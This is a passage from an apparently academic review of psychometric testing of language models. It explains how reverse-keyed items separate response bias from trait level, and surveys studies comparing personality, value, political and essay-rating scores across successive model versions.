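The scalar test cannot distinguish greater concern for security from a general preference for high ratings when the shift is proportional to the loadings. Reverse-keyed items, for which agreement indicates less of the quantity measured, can separate the two, because they move the ratings of such items in opposite directions. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this contrast to study 56 models. They describe one respondent's answer to one item as

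x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

The midpoint of the scale is m, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. θ, which stood for an error variance earlier, is here the respondent's level on the trait, such as neuroticism or the importance of security. The response bias b shifts every answer by the same amount toward the high or low end of the scale, and ε is noise. This is a factor model in which items load +1 or −1 on θ and equally on a second latent variable, b.

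Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The mean answer to the forward items is then F = θ + b, and the mean answer to the reverse items is R = 2m − θ + b. Subtracting R from F cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

trait estimate = m + ½(F − R)

bias estimate = ½(F + R) − m

Both formulas use the answers as given, before the reverse-keyed items are recoded. The first version of *Probable but Not Valid*, a survey audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, made two errors in measuring the tendency to agree. It used F − R, which mostly reflects the trait and gives a score of zero to somebody who agrees with everything. It also compared human data in which the reverse-keyed answers were already recoded with model data in which they were not. Together, these errors put GPT-5.4 mini 1.29 above people on the F − R index, which made it look much more inclined to agree. The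 half-sum puts it only 0.21 human standard deviations above them.

### An update on a six-point scale

Suppose a security scale has equal numbers of forward and reverse items, rated from 1 to 6, so the midpoint is 3.5. After an update, the forward mean rises from 4.0 to 4.5 and the reverse mean from 3.0 to 3.5. The last row of the table shows what would have happened if security had become more important instead.

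| | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Second, if it rates everything higher | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Second, if security matters more | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

A scale with only the forward items would show a rise of 0.5 in both cases. An update can also change both the trait and the response bias. If the forward mean rose to 4.5 and the reverse mean stayed at 3.0, the trait and bias estimates would each rise by 0.25.

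The scalar test would also detect the problem in the middle row, since a change in the latent variable cannot raise scores on both forward and reverse items. But the usual remedy of freeing some intercepts would give the wrong answer. Freeing those of the reverse items makes security appear to have risen by 0.5, while freeing those of the forward items makes it appear to have fallen by 0.5. To find that security did not change, the researcher has to add the bias to the model as a second latent variable.

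The estimated changes do not depend on where the midpoint is, because m cancels when we subtract one wave from the other. This helps with the PVQ, because Schwartz gave its answer scale more points on the side of similarity, with four of the six labels describing some degree of resemblance. If we put the neutral point at 2.5, the first checkpoint has a trait estimate of 3.0 and a bias of 1.0, but the estimated changes are still 0 for the trait and 0.5 for the bias.

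The method assumes that the bias affects forward and reverse items equally. Suppose security really became 0.5 points more important, but the updated checkpoint began overlooking the word "not" in the reverse items and rated them half a point higher instead of lower. The means would again be 4.5 and 3.5, and the formulas would attribute the whole change to bias. With two means and two unknowns, the formulas always fit perfectly, so they cannot reveal this mistake. The researcher would have to check whether ratings of reverse items without negation also rose by half a point.

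Reverse-keyed items also miss some distortions. An update that teaches a model to present itself as more benevolent would raise its ratings of caring portraits and lower its ratings of callous ones. The formulas would count this as a change in the trait, and Meyer and colleagues accept that socially desirable answering would show up in the trait estimate.

### Bias and trait in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues tested 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones, including three Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.4. Each model counted as one respondent and answered each item in a new conversation, with the same wording that people see. The main results used a temperature of zero.

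The researchers used two sets of instruments. The first was the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item Big Five inventory in which 40 to 60 percent of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. They compared the models with 20,993 people who had taken it. The second was a set of 24 questionnaires and behavioural tasks on risk preference, which 1,507 people had completed in a laboratory. In a task, the equivalent of reverse keying is to label the risky option A in some problems and B in others. Together, the sets contained 29 instruments, counting each Big Five trait as one.

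If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means. If they differ mainly in bias, the two means rise and fall together. The correlations between the two means had opposite signs in people and models:

| Trait | 56 models | 51 models whose answers varied | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | +.63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | +.57 | −.74 |
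| Extraversion | +.81 | +.74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | +.55 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | +.59 | −.82 |

The middle column leaves out five models that gave the same number for all 300 items. Negation does not explain the result either, since dropping the negated reverse items changed the correlations by at most .08.

We can turn each correlation into a share of variance. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the two means is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. Each mean has a variance equal to the sum of the two. The correlation ρ is the ratio of these quantities, and rearranging gives

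bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

Across the five traits, response bias explains 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people. For neuroticism, it explains 84 percent of the differences between models and 9 percent of those between people.

Bias can explain a high share of the differences between models either because bias varies a lot or because the trait varies little. If the models varied in bias exactly as much as people do but had only a fiftieth of the human variance in neuroticism, bias would explain about 83 percent of their differences. The individual estimates suggest that both are true. The models varied much more in bias than people did, and they clustered near the midpoint on every trait, perhaps because developers train for similar personalities. Some of the clustering results from the scoring, because a model that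 gives the same answer to every item gets a trait estimate exactly at the midpoint.

Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased. The correlation between absolute bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −.14 and −.25, and was not significant for any trait. Proprietary models were less biased than open-weight ones. Their bias matched the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, but was about twice as large for openness and extraversion. Careless or inconsistent answers add noise to a single person's estimate and can make people look more biased than they are, so Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average of all the human answers. On a summary index covering personality and risk, the human average scored 0.09, while the proprietary models had a mean of 0.23 and the open-weight models 0.48.

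The bias pushed some models toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a similar split for yes-or-no questions, where some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". Meyer and colleagues conclude that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is an unlikely cause, since it should push all models toward agreement. A researcher comparing a model across updates therefore cannot predict which way the bias will change and correct for it in advance.

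### Reliability without a common trait

Response bias also inflates reliability. Across the 29 instruments, the average correlation between items in the models' answers fell as the share of reverse-keyed items rose, with a correlation of −.95, compared with −.41 among people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' average inter-item correlation was .61 and Cronbach's alpha was between .85 and .96, which psychologists would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the inter-item correlation was about zero, and alpha was as low as −.52 for one task.

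The response model accounts for this pattern. Analysts recode the reverse-keyed items before they compute reliability, so that a high score always means more of the trait. Recoding also flips the sign of the bias in those items. Two items with the same keying then have a covariance equal to the trait variance plus the bias variance, and two with opposite keying have a covariance equal to the trait variance minus the bias variance. If a share p of a long questionnaire is reverse-keyed, the average covariance between items is approximately

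trait variance + (1 − 2p)² × bias variance

For example, suppose the trait variance is 0.1, the bias variance 0.5 and the error variance 0.4. For the same respondents, the average inter-item correlation is .6 if all the items are forward-keyed and .1 if half are reverse-keyed. In a short balanced scale, pairs with opposite keying slightly outnumber pairs with the same keying, so alpha can be negative when the trait variance is small.

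The pattern held in all ten presentation formats that Meyer and colleagues tried, with correlations from −.83 to −.95. Some formats reversed the order of the answer options for every item, but this did not help because the items in a scale still moved together. They suggest reversing the options for only half of the items, which might separate bias from trait without rewording them, but they have not tested this.

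A high alpha both before and after an update does not show that the items measure a value at either checkpoint. Passing the metric invariance test also does not show this. If all the items are forward-keyed, a response bias that varies across respondents raises all the covariances between items and looks like a strong common factor.

### Changes in bias between releases

Response bias distorts a comparison of two checkpoints only if the update changes the bias. If both checkpoints overrate every item by 0.8 points, the difference between their scores is still correct. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was stable across similar questionnaires. However, they compared many models at one time and did not follow any model through its releases, so their variance shares do not show whether updates change the bias.

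In the August 2026 audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, several successive model releases answered as the same real employees, about 100 per model. Two of the questionnaires, on attitudes to change at work, contain 13 reverse-keyed items out of 33. The corrected half-sum index is the bias estimate above on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures below show how far each model's average was from the human average, in human standard deviations.

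| Model line | Earlier release | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 and M3 | +0.80 | −0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and 3.5 Flash | +0.91 | +0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | +0.89 | +0.69 |
| GLM 5.1 and 5.2 | +0.26 | +0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5 | −0.35 | −0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | −0.19 | −0.36 |

The bias estimate fell in all six lines, by more than one standard deviation for MiniMax. On a questionnaire with only forward items, such a fall would have looked like a less positive attitude to change. The smaller differences may be noise, as the audit gives no margins of error for them. The models were also answering as employees, and a persona may suppress or add to a model's default bias. Even so, the MiniMax result casts doubt on the assumption that bias stays constant between releases.

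None of these results concern values. Meyer and colleagues studied personality and risk, and the summary index was much higher for the risk instruments (0.51) than for personality (0.30), so the size of the bias in value ratings is an open question. Their main results also rest on one answer per item at a temperature of zero. At that setting, a model that assigns nearly equal probabilities to 4 and 5 always gives the same answer, and a tiny change in those probabilities could move it by a full point. Their response model also leaves out any preference for the extremes or the middle of the scale, and differences in how readily people endorse particular items.

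### Reverse-keyed items and the Portrait Values Questionnaire

The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items. Every portrait describes someone who considers a value important, and GESIS scores each value as the plain mean of its item ratings. The reversal GESIS recommends for the European Social Survey applies to the whole answer scale, so it does not reverse any item relative to the others. A few portraits contain a negative word, such as the one about a person who wants "never to annoy anyone", but agreeing with that portrait still indicates more conformity.

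The PVQ therefore belongs with the instruments on which the models' reliability was most inflated. A researcher also cannot measure a checkpoint's bias on a Big Five inventory and subtract it from the value scores, because Meyer and colleagues found that bias was less consistent across types of instrument than within one type.

Items that measure an opposing value are not a substitute for reverse-keyed items. Security lies opposite stimulation on Schwartz's circle because the two values conflict when people pursue them, but a person can still care about both, so stimulation items cannot simply be treated as reverse-keyed security items. In five human samples that Borg and Bardi analysed, between 76 and 100 percent of the correlations among the ten raw value scores were positive. If a checkpoint rates both security and stimulation half a point higher after an update, it may have become biased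 toward high ratings, or both values may have become more important to it.

Researchers could instead write new reverse-keyed items, such as a portrait of a person who does not mind living in dangerous surroundings. A portrait of someone who seeks out danger would be riskier, since it might measure stimulation instead of security. The first wording contains a negation, which language models handle unreliably, so researchers would want several wordings for each value. New items also need testing, since nobody has shown that they measure the same value as the originals.

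Changing the answer format can remove some kinds of bias. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* gave models the PVQ with the scale running from high to low and from low to high, and averaged the results. Averaging cancels a preference for whichever end of the scale comes first in the prompt, but not a preference for the answer "very much like me", which raises the score in both versions.

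Forced choices between two options also have this problem. In *GYROval*, each option represents one side of a value dimension. Didenko and colleagues say they could not apply the method of Meyer and colleagues because such items have no scale midpoint and no forward or reverse meaning. The second option was the one that counts toward the score in 129 of the 141 items where they could identify the scored side. They kept the option order fixed, so a model that came to favour second options after an update would appear to have changed its values.

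### What centering can and cannot correct

Researchers who use the PVQ usually rely on centering instead, which subtracts the mean rating from each rating. In the PVQ, that mean reflects both response bias and the average importance of all the values, so centering also hides a real rise in every value. If half of the items were reverse-keyed, the importance of the values would cancel out of the mean, and the distance between the mean and the midpoint would estimate the bias. Centering would then remove only the bias. A real rise in every value would be visible because the forward means would go up and the reverse means would go down.

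This loss may be acceptable. Schwartz, as quoted by Borg and Bardi, argues for centering partly because trade-offs between values guide behaviour, so researchers should measure the values' relative importance. A researcher who only wants to know whether security has risen relative to the other values can ignore a uniform rise, whatever caused it.

Centering does not correct changes that affect some items more than others. When only the security items receive higher ratings because the checkpoint responds differently to their wording, almost all of the shift remains, as the earlier example showed. Centering also leaves most of the effect of a change in loadings. If the loadings of both security items in the 21-item version rise from 0.8 to 1.3, a persona's rating on each item rises by 0.5 points if the persona is one unit above zero on the latent variable and falls by 0.5 if it is one unit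 below. After centering, these changes are still about 0.45. If a checkpoint doubles the distance of every rating from the overall mean, a centered security score of 0.2 becomes 0.4, although the order of the values is the same.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had language models rate words on qualities such as morality and arousal. They used a statistical model to divide the variation in ratings into what all the models agreed on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, and each model's own deviations on particular words. The deviations on particular words accounted for 4.8 to 34.0 percent of the variance, depending on the quality. This approach needs no reverse-keyed items and could show which value items an update affects most. But if scores on every PVQ item rose by half a point, it would count the rise as bias, just as centering does.

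Centered scores also cause problems in factor analysis. A respondent's centered ratings across the questionnaire add up to zero, so any one of them can be calculated from the rest. The covariance matrix therefore can't be inverted, as the standard estimation method requires. The constraint also creates negative correlations. If ten centered scores have equal variances and add up to zero, their average correlation must be −1/9, even if the underlying values are unrelated. Analysing only some of the items makes the matrix invertible but doesn't correct the distorted correlations.

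The worst effect of centering on a test of invariance is that a change in one item spreads to the rest. If an update raises the rating of one of 21 items by a full point, centering lowers each of the other 20 by about 0.05. With enough runs, the scalar test would show changed intercepts for items whose raw ratings had not changed, and none of them could serve as a clean anchor.

Centering can make a factor structure clearer when the mean rating is mostly bias. Borg and Bardi cite a study of people with little formal education in which the expected five personality factors appeared only after researchers corrected for each person's mean rating. Big Five questionnaires usually include reverse-keyed items, so the mean contains less of the traits. In the value data, however, the mean rating correlated at .978 or higher with the first principal component, the dimension that captures the most variation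 among the ten scores. That dimension accounted for 27 to 46 percent of the variation, so centering removes much of what a factor model would have to explain.

An analyst can instead keep the raw ratings and add a factor on which every item has the same loading. This factor represents response bias if the questionnaire has reverse-keyed items. The PVQ has none, so the factor represents the general level of the ratings, and the analyst still has to decide whether a change in that level is a change in bias or in values.

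## Repeated questionnaires on successive model versions

Several research groups have given the same questionnaire to successive versions of a language model, usually to measure its personality or political leaning. They compared the scores but did not test whether the items worked the same way in each version. A limited search of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that runs the configural, metric and scalar tests on successive checkpoints of one model. Some studies still report enough about the answers to show whether the scores could have changed because the model used the rating scale differently.

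### Stable averages

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the 44-item Big Five Inventory every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, while the model changed from version 0613 to version 1106. For each trait, they compared the highest and lowest session averages with the average over the whole period. Nine of the ten comparisons showed no significant difference. The exception was the highest agreeableness average, which was 4.37 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.20 over the whole period. The researchers concluded that the update had caused no variation.

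These tests could easily have missed an effect of the update, because they did not compare the two versions directly. If the update had raised agreeableness by 0.1 points in every later session, and each version had answered half the sessions, every session would have differed from the overall average by only 0.05. A non-significant result also does not show that two means are equal.

Even exactly equal means would not show that the questionnaire was invariant. An item's mean depends on its intercept, its loading and the latent mean, and changes in these can cancel out, as they do for this invented security item:

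| | Intercept | Loading | Latent mean | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Second, if security matters more but it rates the item lower | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Second, if the item tracks security more strongly but it rates the item lower | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Averaging over items can hide further changes, because one item's rise may offset another's fall. An update that makes a model more inclined to agree with items regardless of content would raise every raw score on the PVQ, but a scale with equal numbers of forward and reverse items would hide the change.

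Huang and colleagues also found a case where the model probably misread the scale. They gave version 1106 the inventory in 2,500 combinations of instructions, item wordings, languages, answer labels and answer orders. In 77 combinations, the personality profile was far from those in the rest. Nearly all of the 77 listed numbered answers from agreement to disagreement and were in Arabic or Chinese. The researchers suspect that the model had trouble matching the numbers to their meanings in those languages. If an update fixed this, the model's scores under these conditions would change sharply, even though only its reading of the scale had improved.

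Comparing individual answers is a stricter test than comparing averages. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, tested seven models twice, five days apart, with no update in between. They calculated how well the two sets of answers agreed on each of 21 scales. Llama 3 reached at least fair agreement on 17 scales and GPT-4o on 16, but GPT-4 on only six and Gemini on five. Weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was −0.20 for GPT-4's conscientiousness on one inventory. A difference between two versions has to exceed this noise before the question of invariance arises.

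Agreement coefficients can also be uninformative when answers hardly vary. GPT-3 and Mixtral each gave the same answer to all the public self-consciousness items within a session, so Bodroža and colleagues could not calculate agreement for them, even though the answers may not have changed between the two sessions.

### Political scores and strong answers

Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, ran the Political Compass Test 100 times each on March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The test has 62 statements, each with four possible answers and no neutral option. Negative scores are left-wing on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis.

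| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic score | −6.59 | −5.40 |
| Social score | −6.07 | −4.73 |
| Strongly agree | 12% | 2% |
| Agree | 25% | 35% |
| Disagree | 45% | 62% |
| Strongly disagree | 19% | 1% |

GPT-4 scored closer to the centre on both axes, and the differences were highly significant. But GPT-4 gave strong answers only 3 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for GPT-3.5. The overall share of agreement was 37 percent for both models.

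By a rough calculation, the loss of strong answers alone could produce scores close to GPT-4's. If a strong answer counts 2 and a mild one counts 1, GPT-3.5's answers have an average strength of 1.31 and GPT-4's of 1.03, which is 21 percent lower. If GPT-4 had taken the same side as GPT-3.5 on every statement, but with answers weakened evenly by that amount, its scores would be about −5.2 and −4.8. The actual scores were −5.40 and −4.73.

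The real test may weight its statements differently. The answer shares also come from 500 runs per model, apparently including some where the model played a political role. Even so, GPT-4 could have moved this far toward the centre without changing sides on any statement. It may have held the same views less firmly, which would change the latent variable, or it may have learned to avoid the word "strongly", which would change the thresholds.

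The same study also gave both models a 50-item Big Five questionnaire 100 times. Openness fell from 84.75 percent for GPT-3.5 to 75.08 percent for GPT-4, agreeableness from 85.23 to 75.23, and conscientiousness from 81.23 to 75.03. GPT-4 almost never used the two end points of the five-point scale, which made up 29 percent of GPT-3.5's answers. If the percentages run from 0 for the lowest possible score to 100 for the highest, a respondent gets exactly 75 by always choosing the milder of the two answers that indicate the trait. All three of GPT-4's scores are almost exactly 75, so they may be as high as it could score while almost never using the end points.

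Neuroticism rose from 46.63 to 67.33 percent. Milder answers cannot explain this rise, because they would move the score toward 50 but not past it. A greater tendency to agree is also an unlikely explanation, since GPT-4 agreed with fewer statements overall. Either the trait itself changed, or GPT-4 responded differently to the content of the items.

Weber and colleagues asked each model to answer in four roles: a member of the authoritarian left, the authoritarian right, the libertarian left and the libertarian right. The results suggest that the structure changed, but the study did not test factor structure, loadings or intercepts.

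| Role | GPT-3.5 economic | GPT-3.5 social | GPT-4 economic | GPT-4 social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian left | −7.10 | −2.95 | −6.37 | 2.21 |
| Authoritarian right | 2.80 | 3.84 | 3.06 | 4.86 |
| Libertarian right | 2.06 | 1.88 | 1.78 | −3.02 |
| Libertarian left | −6.34 | −6.47 | −6.11 | −5.51 |

GPT-3.5 scored as libertarian when it played the authoritarian left and as authoritarian when it played the libertarian right. GPT-4 scored on the correct side in all four roles. Across the roles, the economic and social scores correlate at .92 for GPT-3.5 but only .37 for GPT-4. Four roles are far too few for a factor analysis, but a larger set of similar roles might yield a single left–right factor in GPT-3.5 and two separate factors in GPT-4. Configural invariance would then fail.

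*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) had models take the Political Compass Test as 200,000 personas and measured how much of the political space their answers covered. It found that version updates had limited effect on this coverage. But two versions can cover the same area while placing the same personas at different points in it, so equal coverage is weak evidence that the items work the same way in both.

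Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, extended the comparison to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, with 4,000 generated answers in total. They found that newer versions appear less left-leaning but still imitate progressive personality profiles. They also propose a framework for repeated testing in which researchers fix each version by its dated identifier, use several prompts, estimate drift between versions, correlate different questionnaires, and vary how the model receives its role. These steps guard against errors such as comparing the wrong versions or relying on one wording, but none tests whether the statements relate to political leaning in the same way in each version. If strong answers became rarer again after GPT-4, that alone could make newer versions appear less left-leaning.

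Scores based on written answers can have a similar problem. *Changing Tunes* asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on political topics every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out. They also became less certain and more hedged. If the scoring places hedged answers nearer the centre, a left-leaning model that starts to hedge will appear to move right, even if it would still pick the same side when forced to choose.

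Changes in individual items are more informative than changes in a total score. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) collected daily ratings from several chatbots in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. It measured drift as the average absolute difference between ratings of the same item on different days. For presidential actions, drift after 25 days was only 0.06 to 0.14 points higher than after one day in most models. The exception was Mistral, whose drift rose from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because of one mid-month change to its system.

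The drift was also uneven. After 25 days, a quarter of the actions had drifted by more than 0.6 to 0.7 points in most models and by more than 1.15 in Mistral. A uniform change in scale use would affect all items about equally, so a large difference between items would suggest a more specific change. But absolute differences also include random variation between runs, which may be greater for some items, and do not show direction. Checking whether Mistral's ratings had all moved the same way would require the average signed change for each action.

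### Value scores for Mistral Small and GPT-4o

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison for Schwartz's values. The researchers used GPT-4o to write five replies to each of 104 real requests for advice or information. People rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts and completed the 21-item PVQ. A reply became an item for a value if its ratings correlated at .3 or more with people's scores on that value.

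The researchers then asked 44 models to rate the replies on the same six-point scale. They set the temperature to 0 and averaged the ratings over six prompts, three of which listed the answers in reverse order. The scores below are centered, so zero is a model's average rating across all items.

| Value | Mistral Small, Sept. 2024 | Mistral Small, Jan. 2025 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPT-4o, Aug. 2024 | GPT-4o, Nov. 2024 |
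|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Benevolence | −0.22 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Conformity | 0.19 | −0.13 | 0.15 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Tradition | −0.57 | −0.74 | −0.35 | −0.42 | −0.53 |
| Security | −0.15 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Power | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.22 |
| Achievement | −0.02 | −0.52 | −0.41 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| Hedonism | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
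| Stimulation | 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Self-direction | −0.38 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

Security rose by 0.74 points between the two versions of Mistral Small, more than the half point in the invented example. Benevolence rose by 1.14 points and replaced stimulation as the highest-scoring value. Across the ten values, the two Mistral profiles correlate at only .06, while the three GPT-4o profiles correlate at .90 to .95.

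Han and colleagues also scored the models on the Big Five with the same method, but without centering. These scores show that the two versions of Mistral Small used the scale very differently:

| Trait | Sept. 2024 | Jan. 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.86 | 4.29 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.40 | 3.93 |
| Extraversion | 1.97 | 3.54 |
| Agreeableness | 2.04 | 3.68 |
| Neuroticism | 1.89 | 3.89 |

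All five traits rose by at least 1.5 points, including neuroticism, which usually goes with lower scores on the other traits. The older version's ratings averaged about 2 ("not like me") on every trait. It may have taken the question about its "own thoughts" literally and denied having any, while the newer version compared itself with the replies.

Centering removes a uniform rise like this from the value scores, but it does not remove a difference in spread. The standard deviation of the value scores nearly doubled, from 0.27 to 0.50. A version that rates almost everything near the bottom of the scale has little room to rate some replies lower than others, so its profile will be flatter.

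But stretching a flat profile would not reorder the values or turn negative scores positive. Security, benevolence and self-direction all went from below the model's average to well above it. A general response bias is therefore not enough to explain the change. Either the model's priorities changed, or its reading of the items changed more for some values than for others. For example, if the older version denied having thoughts mainly when a reply gave personal advice, values with many such replies would have received lower scores.

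GPT-4o changed much less. Benevolence and universalism fell with each release, while security fell from 0.32 to 0.14 and then rose to 0.30. All five Big Five scores, again including neuroticism, fell between May and August and were above their May levels by November. This suggests that the general level of GPT-4o's ratings also moved between releases. Han and colleagues give no margins of error for the value scores, so the drop in security could be noise.

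Han and colleagues' reliability check does not show whether the scores are comparable across versions. Cronbach's alpha was between .76 and .96 for the ten values, but they calculated it across many models, not within each version. The items for each value are also all forward-keyed, and Meyer and colleagues found that such scales have inflated alphas when models differ in response bias. Han and colleagues did not test whether the items had the same loadings or intercepts in successive versions.

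Their data could support a partial check, because people's ratings of some replies correlated negatively with a value. One reply suggested urban exploration as a free thrill to someone who spends impulsively out of boredom, and its ratings correlated at −.34 with security. A researcher could treat such replies as reverse-keyed security items without negation. But many of them express an opposing value, and this one also correlated at .28 with stimulation.

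### Trends across different tests

Comparisons over time are even harder to interpret when the questionnaire changes along with the model. Cadei and Internò (2025), in *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, propose that models increasingly give socially desirable answers because developers train them on human feedback and on text from earlier models. They collected published Big Five scores for 31 models released between 2019 and 2024 and rescaled each trait from 0 to 1. Their index of social desirability adds openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and subtracts neuroticism and extraversion. The index rose by 0.047 a year, a highly significant trend. Conscientiousness rose fastest, by 0.077 a year.

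However, the older and newer models had mostly taken different tests. Five models, all released by March 2023, took the Machine Personality Inventory, in which a model rates short descriptions of itself. Fifteen, all released in January 2023 or later, took TRAIT, in which a model chooses how to act in a described situation. The average conscientiousness score is 0.59 in the first group and 0.85 in the second, and the groups' average release dates are about two years apart. If the difference in tests alone caused this gap, it would still look like a rise of about 0.13 a year, which is more than the trend Cadei and Internò estimated.

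Rescaling gives the tests the same end points but does not make them comparable, because a score of 0.7 on one may reflect a different level of conscientiousness from 0.7 on the other. To link two tests, psychometricians give both to some of the same respondents or include common anchor items. In this dataset, each model has scores from only one test.

Part of the trend may still be real. Among the ten models that took the Big Five Inventory, conscientiousness rose from 3.19 for GPT-3 in 2020 to 4.15 for GPT-4 in 2023. The six later models scored between 4.00 and 4.56, with no clear further rise. Cadei and Internò acknowledge that the tests overlapped only partly and that researchers had sometimes run them under different conditions. They recommend giving all models the same tests with the same prompts. This would separate the effect of the test from that of the release date, and researchers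 could then examine whether the items work the same way in old and new models.

### The closest existing tests

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) is the closest study to a full invariance test across checkpoints. It ran the whole sequence of invariance tests on answers from a language model, but compared simulated men with simulated women rather than different checkpoints. The configural model had a CFI of .954. Requiring equal loadings lowered CFI only to .953, although chi-square rose by 36.9 with 19 degrees of freedom, enough to reject equal loadings at the 5 percent level. Requiring equal intercepts lowered CFI to .932 and raised chi-square by another 273.

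The paper calls the scalar model's fit acceptable but the evidence for scalar invariance limited. By the usual .01 limit, scalar invariance fails, so the average scores of the simulated men and women are not comparable. A researcher could run the same sequence of tests on two checkpoints instead of two genders. These results do not indicate how that would turn out, because one model portrayed both groups here, whereas an update changes the model that produces the answers.

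Studies of people often omit the test too. *Fitting RI-CLPM Is Not Enough* (2026) reviewed 186 articles that used a popular statistical model for analyzing repeated measurements of the same people. Of 597 variables that required evidence of invariance, the articles tested or reported it for only 214 (36 percent) and established scalar invariance for 98 (16 percent). The omission is more serious for language models, because a single update can change a model's whole manner of answering.

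*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) cites an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences of GPT models. If an update changed how a model responds to such labels, a prompt repeated word for word could produce different preferences even if nothing else had changed. Lin warns that apparent evidence of a psychological quality may be an artifact of the model version.

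Researchers who train the model themselves have the advantage of knowing what they changed. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed models through post-training and measured how far they moved toward supporting, neutral or opposing stances on topics such as abortion and climate change. In one condition, the training favoured opposing answers. The score for opposing stances on abortion rose by 0.68 with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but by only 0.07 with SimPO, a related method.

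If a model's answers shift in the direction it was trained, that is easier to interpret as a change in the stances it expresses than an unexplained shift between two commercial releases. But the training may also have changed how the model interprets questions about abortion or how bluntly it answers them, and the size of the shift does not show how much each change contributed.

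## Controlled comparisons of how versions use a rating scale

When two versions of a model rate the same essays, any consistent difference in the ratings comes from the versions, because the quality of the essays hasn't changed. A value questionnaire lacks this control because an update may change the values it is meant to measure. Several studies from 2026 hold the material fixed and vary the model's version or settings, which shows directly how much its answers can change.

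### Severity in essay marking

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each model scored every essay three times on five competencies, for a total between 0 and 1,000. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. A model's severity is the distance between its average score and the average human score for the same essays. The panel included five pairs of older and newer versions:

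| Older and newer version | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores, older / newer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 | .51 / .51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 | .51 / .53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 | .55 / .56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 | .47 / .50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | .50 / .53 |

Sunkavalli used a permutation test to rule out chance. If two versions were equally severe, it would make no difference which score belonged to which version. The test therefore swaps the two scores for a random selection of essays, records the largest average difference among the five pairs, and repeats this many times. All five actual shifts were larger than 99 percent of these maxima.

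The correlations with human scores hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at them would have missed a fall of 133 points. The direction of change was also unpredictable, as Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much more severe with the next.

Severity corresponds to an intercept in the factor model. Let qⱼ be the quality of essay j and t the version that marks it:

Xⱼₜ = αₜ + λₜqⱼ + εⱼₜ

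The essays take the place of respondents, and the loading λₜ describes how strongly a version's scores respond to quality. Both versions mark the same essays, so the latent part of Oort's formula is zero and the change in the average score is

(α₂ − α₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁)q̄

where q̄ is the average quality. The fall of 133 points could come from the intercept alone or partly from the loading. With a lower loading, the best essays would lose more points than the weakest.

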